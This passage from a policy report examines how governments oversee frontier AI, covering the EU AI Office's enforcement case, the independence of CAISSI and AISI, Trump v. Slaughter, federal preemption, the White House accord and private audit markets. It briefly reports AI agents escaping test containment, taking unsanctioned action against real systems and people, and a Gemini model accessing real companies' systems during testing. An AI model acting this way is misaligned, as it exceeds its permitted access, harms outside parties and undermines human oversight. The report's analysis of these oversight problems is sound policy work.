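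The case so far supports the request for verification more strongly than it supports a recall. OpenAI missed internal warnings, and outsiders found the wiki. EU regulators would have learned little from recalling an unreleased model, but evaluators with access to the logs could have checked how often agents escaped and whether the fixes worked. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

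### Capacity and authority so far

The AI Office sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers began, which is quick for a safety unit of around 40 people. It also recognised that the companies' voluntary documents were not enough. But in early December it was still assessing replies, and by then California had already sued OpenAI. The office has not yet shown in this case that it can test a frontier model and reach its own conclusion.

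The Commission's authority over unreleased models is mostly untested. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Sending questions to a company does little to prove this, because the company may answer to stay on good terms while still believing that the law doesn't apply. Once the Commission accuses a company of a breach, it will have to commit to a legal argument, which the company can then challenge in court.

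The case could succeed without a fine. The Commission would need to find out how many incidents there were and whom they affected in the EU, then get binding promises from the companies to contain agents during tests and have independent experts check that they keep them. It should also publish enough of its legal reasoning for other developers to know how the law applies to them. Those developers include Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test.

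A court ruling against the Commission would be a setback, but a useful one if it came early and the EU then changed the law. Küsters suggests copying aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. He thinks the Commission could also use guidance or the code of practice to explain how companies should report incidents that happen before release. But if the narrow reading is right, guidance can't create a duty that the Act leaves out, so legislators would have to amend the Act.

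The Commission would fail if it closed the case based on the companies' own accounts, or if it spent years on a fine that a court then cancelled because the Act never covered the tests. It could also back down under American pressure. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July, according to The Next Web. If the Commission dropped the investigations for that reason, developers would learn that they could ignore even the duties that clearly apply to them.

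## Where should the overseer sit, and how independent should it be?

The European Commission enforces the AI Act and also negotiates the EU's trade deals, so an American tariff threat puts pressure on the same institution that decides whether to fine OpenAI. A separate AI regulator would have no trade deal to protect, but a company or a foreign government might ignore it more easily. Governments have tried four main arrangements, and many use more than one.

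### Four places to put an overseer

A new agency can hire people solely to oversee AI, and its director never has to weigh that work against other duties, such as dealing with failing banks or unsafe toys. When something goes wrong, the public knows who was responsible. But a new agency takes years to build. The AI Office waited more than two years for its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. An agency that talks to the same handful of companies every week is also prone to regulatory capture, drifting towards serving the industry instead of the public. The United Arab Emirates created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data in June 2026, and a Kenyan bill would create an AI commissioner (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

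Sector regulators already know their industries and have powers they can use at once. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the UK relies on them. Even regulators' advice can change what firms do. Schwab and colleagues looked at five sets of financial guidance on AI, none of which created a legal duty. Four came from authorities writing to firms they already supervised, and a bank that ignores its supervisor can expect to be questioned at their next meeting. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that in Chile, a recommendation from the consumer agency led chatbots on commercial websites to identify themselves as AI.

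A sector regulator has authority only over firms in its sector. A banking supervisor can tell a bank how to use Claude but can't tell Anthropic how to train the model. South Korea has a binding AI law with a compute threshold, but in July 2026 only its voluntary guidelines for financial companies called for reporting serious AI incidents. The government was consulting on a rule for the largest models that might fill part of this gap.

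A unit close to the head of government can settle arguments between departments and get a worrying test result to someone who can act on it the same day. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But politics may also affect the unit's findings. A leader may want good news about an industry that is supporting the economy, or bad news about a company he dislikes. His successor may not care about the subject at all.

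The remaining option is a central institute that tests models and passes the results to whoever has the power to act. Britain's AISI is the best-known example. Besides sharing its evaluators, such an institute can notice patterns that no single regulator would see. If the same flaw appears in three companies' models, a hospital regulator and a bank supervisor may each see only one odd incident. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports of such incidents in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. A testing institute fails when it finds something dangerous and nobody acts, or when companies stop letting it test their models.

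### What twenty governments have chosen

The study by Schwab and colleagues is the best available source on how common these arrangements are. It covers "middle powers", which it defines as influential jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. These include the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and the EU, but not the United States or China.

Five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They used an eight-step test to decide whether each document was about general-purpose AI, which excluded many that only mentioned it. They then split the documents into provisions, usually one for each section, and copied the exact wording. For each provision, they recorded who had to do what, how strongly it was worded and the consequences of not complying. They covered four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and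 detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a result too. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

The researchers' final set had 101 documents and 382 provisions, of which only 22% were in binding law. The documents named 144 public bodies. Of these, 113 existed before they took on AI work, and 31 were created specifically for AI or would be if a bill passes.

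About 48% of the 144 bodies had enforcement powers. The share was about 58% among the older bodies but only 13% among the AI-specific ones, or four of 31: the EU's AI Office, two authorities in the Emirates, and the Kenyan commissioner, a post that doesn't exist yet. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.

These numbers describe formal powers. The researchers did not measure whether a body had the staff to use its powers, and they left out defence and national security. The 58% figure also makes the older bodies look stronger than they are, because a data protection authority that can fine a hospital for leaking records counts as an enforcer even if it could do nothing about a model that helps people make weapons. Of the 97 provisions in sector-specific documents, only four dealt with evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of those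 was enforceable.

### Should the people who test also punish?

Some of these governments probably forgot to finish setting up oversight, but a government may also have good reasons to keep its testers away from enforcement. India has planned an incident database that carries no threat of a penalty, so that companies will report more. Schwab and colleagues call this a design choice, and India was the only jurisdiction they found making it.

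American aviation has worked this way for fifty years. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by the space agency NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away a pilot's licence, asked NASA to run the system because pilots did not trust the FAA with these reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

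An AI company may be more open with an evaluator that can't fine anyone, because it has less reason to have its lawyers check every answer. The evaluator's results may also be more believable because it isn't trying to win a case. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute recommends making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and opposes turning it into a regulator.

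The campaign group ControlAI wants the opposite. It would make AISI an independent regulator, under the science department, with the power to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. One argument for this is that information gets lost between institutions. The people who ran a test know how strong the evidence is and what they didn't have time to try, but an enforcer reading their summary may not. A confidentiality agreement with the company may also forbid the testers from sharing what they found. The enforcer would then have to repeat the test, which it may not have the staff to do.

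A tester without enforcement powers can also find a problem and be unable to stop it. In July 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests, with 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. AISI could publish that number and warn the companies, but it couldn't order any of them to fix a model.

A government could separate testing from regulation by giving a testing institute the legal right to examine models and a duty to report serious findings to a regulator, which would decide what to do. Companies would be less candid than if nothing they told the institute could be used against them. To limit this, the law could follow aviation in protecting a company that promptly reports a near miss, but not one that hides an accident. This seems better than merging the two bodies, provided that the regulator keeps enough experts of its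 own to understand the findings.

### CAISSI moves towards the White House

America's testing centre has no enforcement powers and little protection from politics. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Because Congress never established it in law, the Trump administration could change its name and purpose without congressional approval. It renamed the centre CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.

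In April 2026 the centre lost its new director, Collin Burns, within days of hiring him. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. That account comes from a senior Commerce official quoted by the news site The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

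Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't done so in November.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its AI decisions. In November, two former officials confirmed to the Associated Press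 that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No one has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders can hardly check while the centre publishes nothing. The White House also has a conflict of interest, because it wants American companies to stay ahead of China's, and a report that one of their best models is unsafe could delay its release. Politics could also bias the findings against a company, since the administration has fought publicly with Anthropic and might welcome bad results for its models.

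Others think the move could help. A small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to overlook, and the people who could delay a release or send help in an emergency work at the White House. Being closer to the president might also bring the centre more money, though in November it still had $10 million a year. The influence seems real, but officials describe the arrangement as informal, so there is no public record of who asked for what.

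A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The members put off deciding the centre's budget and whether to keep a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. A statute would stop a president from closing the centre on his own, but he could still choose a loyal director or ask to see reports before they came out, unless Congress also wrote in protections against that.

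### AISI and the AI Office

AISI's formal position is much like CAISI's. It is a research organisation inside the British science department, according to its web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Like CAISI, it was founded without a statute and tests models only if their developers agree, but it has more money and much steadier leadership.

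AISI has also been close to the head of government for some time. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until she left both jobs at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter. British ministers could interfere with AISI's findings much as the White House could with CAISSI's, but the difference so far is that AISI still publishes its work.

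| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Commerce Department, with some officials reporting to the White House | Science department | European Commission |
| Legal basis | No founding statute | No founding statute | A Commission decision and the AI Act |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | The Commission can require it |
| Penalties | None | None | Fines, imposed by the Commission |

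AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September. The White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI regained access after 17 days, a long delay when a model may be only weeks from release.

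In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory right of access and of a power to halt a model's deployment. The government has not committed to filling them. In a letter to the committee's chair in September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Speaking on 30 November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations.

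A British right of access would have limits, because most leading developers are based in the United States or China. If the White House again asked an American company to hold a model back, the company would have to choose between going against its own president and breaking the law in a medium-sized foreign market. It might avoid the choice by delaying its British launch. Still, a company that wanted to cooperate with Britain could cite a legal duty, which would be harder for the White House to oppose than voluntary cooperation.

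The AI Office has the powers AISI lacks, but it is not an independent agency. Prabhakar and colleagues describe enforcement of the AI Act as divided between the office, the Commission and national authorities. The Act gives the Commission the enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the office. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so the office has some protection from the French or German government. It has much less protection from the commissioners themselves, who also want Europe's AI industry to grow and European exports to reach America.

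The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, until Congress decided that the two jobs conflicted and split the agency up in 1974. The EU could likewise move enforcement to a separate agency, but it would lose the Commission's decades of experience in fining large technology companies and defending those fines in court. A smaller change would be to keep the AI Office where it is but let its scientists publish their conclusions about a model before the commissioners decide what to do.

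### What legal independence consists of

A law can protect an overseer from several kinds of pressure. It can give the head of the agency a fixed term of, say, seven years, so that they don't need to be reappointed by every new government. It can also let the government dismiss the head only for specified reasons, such as neglecting the job. An agency with its own budget, from industry fees or a grant covering several years, is harder to punish by cutting its funds. And if the law sets a deadline for publishing test results, nobody can withhold them without being noticed.

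The protections work best together, because a director whom nobody can fire may still soften a report if next year's budget depends on it. Independence can also leave a government stuck for years with a director who is honest but bad at the job.

Even full legal protection doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act independently. Britain's Financial Services Authority took no orders from ministers over individual banks, yet its chairman still felt the need to reassure Tony Blair that its supervision was light.

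CAISSI's public record shows none of these protections. The duty to publish would be the easiest to add and might do the most good, since it would have required the centre either to keep issuing reports in 2026 or to explain publicly why it had stopped.

### How Trump v. Slaughter limits Congress

In the United States, Congress can no longer give a regulator's leaders full protection from removal. Since 1914 the law had allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these. The administration told her that her service didn't fit its priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

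Slaughter sued and won in a lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 U.S. Supreme Court decision that had protected such officials. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent.

Roberts's argument is partly about democracy. He says officials who enforce the law use the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them. Only then are they "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", in his words quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. If an AI regulator let a disaster happen, voters could blame the president, who couldn't claim that he had no control over the regulator. The weakness is that people vote for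 a president over many things at once, and few would change their vote because he pressured a regulator to approve a model.

Any federal agency that could fine OpenAI or take its models off the market would almost certainly be using executive power. Congress could give its director a seven-year term, but the president could still fire the director at any time. Roberts acknowledged that some offices have no executive power and gave the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, NPR reports. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the court ruled the same day that the administration had wrongly fired a Federal Reserve governor without letting her argue her case. The line between these offices and executive agencies isn't entirely clear, because the Federal Reserve also supervises banks. But the court let the president fire a member of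 the FTC, so it would probably let a president fire the head of an AI regulator too.

The decision leaves the other protections largely intact. Congress can still require an agency to publish its findings and fund it for several years in advance. It can also create independent bodies to help with its own work, as Roberts himself wrote. One such body is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies. The president can't fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. An AI testing institute set up the same way could examine models and report to Congress even if the White House disliked the results.

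In exchange, the institute would have to give up enforcement. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. So separating testing from enforcement, which is also a way to win companies' trust, may now be the only way for the United States to have a federal AI evaluator whom the president can't dismiss.

The institute would still need models to test, and a company might refuse to hand them over. Congress could require companies to provide access, but the executive branch or a court would have to enforce that requirement.

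### Washington or the states?

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's control over federal officials. The president can't fire state officials such as California's elected attorney general, so they are the main enforcers of AI rules outside his control. They have been active, and at least eight states sued OpenAI in October. How long state officials keep this role depends largely on Congress, which can override state laws with a federal one, a power known as preemption.

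A federal law can preempt state law by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as American medical privacy rules do, or by setting a single standard that states may not add to. AI companies mostly want a single standard because they sell the same model everywhere and would rather not comply with fifty versions of the same rule. They also have a reasonable argument about capacity, since few states could hire a team able to test a frontier model, and none has the federal government's classified intelligence about weapons.

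Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would put the testing centre into law, add safety rules for frontier models, and preempt many state AI laws. OpenAI released its own plan the same week, which Khan (2026) goes through line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would copy the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal statute, then stop states from regulating the same risks. Developers would also have to let the testing centre evaluate their most capable models before release, whereas the White House's June executive order made such evaluations voluntary.

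Khan objects that Congress could override the state laws on the day it passed the statute, while the federal system would take years to build. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, for example, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's plan leaves the centre to work out such methods later, together with the companies it will be measuring. In the meantime, California's SB 53 would be gone, with no working replacement.

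The federal evaluation would also be limited. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without its verdict. Eight days later, Anthropic published a competing plan, modelled on the FAA, that would let the government stop or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could fire the official in charge for using that power.

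The wording of the preemption clause matters as much as its timing. OpenAI's plan would preempt state rules about "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects years of lawsuits over what that covers. California's case over the Hugging Face attack, for example, relies on consumer protection and nuisance laws, which would normally survive preemption. But the case is about AI agents escaping from a laboratory, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to argue that the clause covers it.

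Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal centre has published its methods and evaluated a few models. It could also write one national standard and let the states help enforce it. The FTC enforces the federal law on children's online privacy, for example, but state attorneys general can sue under it too. AI companies would then have a single set of rules, and a president who wanted to protect a favoured developer would have to persuade fifty state attorneys general, as well as his own officials, not to enforce them.

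## Can private auditors and voluntary pledges replace public capacity?

President Trump does not want heavy federal regulation of AI or fifty different sets of state rules. He has asked the companies to regulate themselves and to pay outsiders to check that they do. These outsiders are **external auditors**, private bodies that check a company's safety claims or practices. If they did this well, a government could oversee AI with far fewer experts of its own.

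### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his name for AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company will monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports.

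The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to do.

| Promise | Deadline | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | When the controls must fully work |
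| Internal team | In place by 31 December | Whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December | What to audit, by what standard and by when |
| Board committee | First review by 31 January, as an aim | Whether anyone outside the company sees its conclusions |

A company could meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that day, before the auditor examines any models. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to controls around "critical areas". Nobody has defined these areas, and the accord has no clear penalties, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

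The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the FTC, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until mid-February to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk.

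The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies in October that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. One of them, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The system could be useful because state reporting laws don't cover most near misses. But the task force didn't discuss any new rules at its first meeting, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

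Companies are again promising to find an auditor, but the pledges made three years earlier show how little can follow. In July 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, which are not among the six signatories of Trump's accord. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted that they didn't specify who would audit the technology. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden signed an executive order on AI the next month, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

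### The case for cooperation

The administration's argument starts with China. Trump sees AI as a race with no second place. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump wants minimal regulation so that the United States keeps its lead. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes the task force as part of the same policy.

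The voluntary approach has some merit even for people who don't share Trump's view of China. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The companies that signed the accord are due to have auditors about three months later. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, and a company can fix a bad procedure faster than a legislature can amend a law. Companies that disagree about the risks can also agree to a voluntary text. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

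The accord also allows for later laws, but its supporters seem to disagree about whether any should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when it costs them money. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that reducing the risks takes legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, according to the article. Companies that had done the least therefore have the most to change under the accord, and they are the most likely to fall short when there is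 no penalty.

The public is sceptical too. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The article also reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The accord gives the public little evidence of whether the White House will be lenient with OpenAI, and the donation doesn't prove that it will.

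The promises might still have some legal force. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception if it misleads customers. Under SB 53, California could also seek a penalty from a company that put its auditing promise in its safety framework and then broke it. A cautious company will therefore probably leave the promise out of its framework.

### Illinois makes the audits compulsory

Illinois has made a similar promise a legal requirement. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

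Annual audits are more useful than a single audit because the auditor can check whether the company fixed last year's problems. A company also can't drop audits required by state law when a report embarrasses it or a new president loses interest. But the first audits under the accord could come a year or more before the first in Illinois. By 2028 the developers will probably have replaced today's models several times, and Congress may have overridden the state law.

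Voluntary and legally required audits could support each other. If the companies publish how their first voluntary audits worked, Illinois can learn from that experience instead of guessing. The legal requirement also makes it worthwhile for auditing firms to hire and train people early, because they know they will have customers in 2028.

Even if audits are compulsory, someone still has to decide what the auditor should look for. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety framework won't find out whether the commitments in that framework are too weak.

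### A market for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose giving private overseers a larger role. A government would first decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private firms would then apply for a licence to oversee developers by showing that their methods would achieve those outcomes. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm, but could choose which one. The government would supervise the private regulators and take away the licence of any that failed.

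Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the money and speed to develop good oversight methods themselves. A private regulator could pay industry salaries, raise money from investors and profit from inventing a better test. Developers would have a reason to choose the regulator that achieved the required outcomes at the lowest cost. They could also choose the most lenient one, so the proposal depends on the government being willing to withdraw lenient regulators' licences.

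California considered a voluntary version in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's licence if, for example, it lost its independence from the industry or its methods became obsolete. The legislature passed SB 53 that year but not SB 813.

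Legal protection would encourage developers to seek certification voluntarily. It would also make a bad certificate more harmful, because victims of an unsafe model would find it harder to sue and courts would be less able to correct the private body's mistakes.

Both schemes still need a government that can tell a good overseer from a bad one. Officials can judge overseers of self-driving cars by comparing crash counts within a year or two, but they can't judge overseers of catastrophic risks this way. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, but a careless private regulator lets the risk rise to 1 in 100. The regulator would still have about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of going ten years without a catastrophe, despite allowing 100 times the accepted risk.

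The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results. Officials would need to know whether the regulator's tests could find a dangerous ability and whether its staff had enough access to models and enough computing power, and they would have to run some tests themselves. A regulatory market can save a government a lot of routine work, but the government would still need experts who understand frontier models, as it would for direct oversight, although probably fewer of them.

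### The customer is always right

The main weakness of private auditing is that the audited company usually picks and pays the auditor. An auditor who writes a damning report may lose the client, and other companies that hear about it may decide not to hire them. Even without a bribe, auditors can favour a client by choosing an easier test, accepting an explanation too quickly or describing a serious failure as an "area for improvement".

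Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators officially recognised the agencies, and banks chose and paid the ones that rated their mortgage securities. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of these ratings may have been honest mistakes, since almost everyone underestimated the fall in house prices, but the agencies had little reason to check more carefully.

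Financial auditing is the usual model for a better system. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to their clients and put an independent committee of the client's board in charge of hiring them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audits and can punish auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but without the inspections few outsiders would know about these failures.

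The White House accord copies the board committee but not the public inspectors. It also creates a tiny market for audits. If three auditing firms each took two of the six companies, losing one client would cost a firm half its income from this work. Evaluators who already study frontier models have another reason to soften their criticism, because they depend on the companies for access to the next model.

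### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required many factories to have a private firm audit their pollution every year and send the results to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

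Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new audit system for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Other technicians repeated the readings at some of these factories soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

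Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which suggests the auditors made them up. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their customer.

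Pollution also fell at the factories in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This modest improvement came mostly from the worst polluters. The regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, but it tended to reserve these penalties for extreme violations, so honest reports mattered most to the factories that polluted most. If the regulator had been unable to punish anyone, better audits might have improved the data without reducing pollution.

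The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if auditors had still expected to win the factory's business later, and the repeat measurements might have worked on their own.

In a second experiment, published in 2018, the same researchers had the regulator inspect a random group of factories about twice as often as usual, but average pollution barely changed. The regulator was already inspecting the factories it suspected most, and most of the extra visits went to less serious cases. Honest private audits can help an office with few inspectors decide where to send them.

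### What carries over to AI

AI audits have the same conflict of interest, and part of the same remedy applies. A government could charge each developer a fee, pool the money and assign the auditors itself. If each annual audit cost $5 million, the accord's six signatories would pay a total of $30 million a year, three times the annual budget of CAISSI, the federal testing centre. Purely random assignment would be difficult because there are only a handful of qualified auditors, and some of them used to work for the developers. Officials could instead draw from those without a conflict and change the auditor every few years.

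Checking the auditors would be much harder for AI. In Gujarat, everyone knew the legal limit, and a second technician could put a probe into the same chimney. AI has no agreed limit for most dangers, and a weak test can miss what a model can do. An AI auditor can therefore mislead without inventing a number, by running a weak test and reporting the result truthfully. Anyone who repeats that test will get the same reassuring result. A second evaluator has to design a better test to discover the problem, which takes more skill than repeating the first one.

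Auditors could start with factual questions, such as whether a test environment had a route to the internet, how many alerts the staff reviewed, and who could copy a model's weights. These facts mattered more in the Hugging Face breach than a precise judgement of what the model could do, since OpenAI's staff had seen an alert and let the test continue. A second auditor could check such facts in the logs without settling how to measure dangerous abilities.

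Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, so one dishonest audit did limited damage and researchers could spot patterns across them. With six developers, a single bad audit could miss a problem that affects hundreds of millions of users. A regulator that can re-check only a fifth of audits would do better to re-check part of every developer's audit each year than the whole of one developer's.

### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

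The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers do some of its certification work. It could never hire enough engineers to check every part of every design, and flying became extremely safe while this system was in use. But from 2009, Boeing itself chose the employees who did the work. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 of them acted on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office that supervised Boeing had around 45 people.

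The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down if it appeared to be climbing too steeply. Boeing first told the FAA that the software could move part of the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers didn't know. The software also relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

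Some Boeing employees who worked for the FAA were under pressure from their own managers. In a 2016 company survey, later released by a US House committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA would have had trouble noticing this. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency's engineers knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and that the office supervising Boeing needed more staff with the right experience.

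Delegation can weaken a regulator gradually. Engineers who mostly review other people's paperwork get less practice at finding faults in a design, and the most ambitious may leave for the company that does the hands-on work. As the agency loses expertise, it has more reason to delegate. The FAA at least started with decades of expertise. A government that leaves AI testing to private auditors from the beginning may never acquire any, and it won't know what its auditors have missed.

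After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA took back some tasks from Boeing, including the final inspection of each new plane. It could do this because it still employed qualified inspectors. If an AI auditor failed today, most governments would have no staff able to take over its work.

### When private audits add something

Private audits are most likely to help when the auditor works for the regulator, regardless of who pays. The regulator should assign the auditor, receive the full report at the same time as the developer, and decide who gets the next contract. An auditor who reports a serious danger also needs protection from being sued or cut off by the developer.

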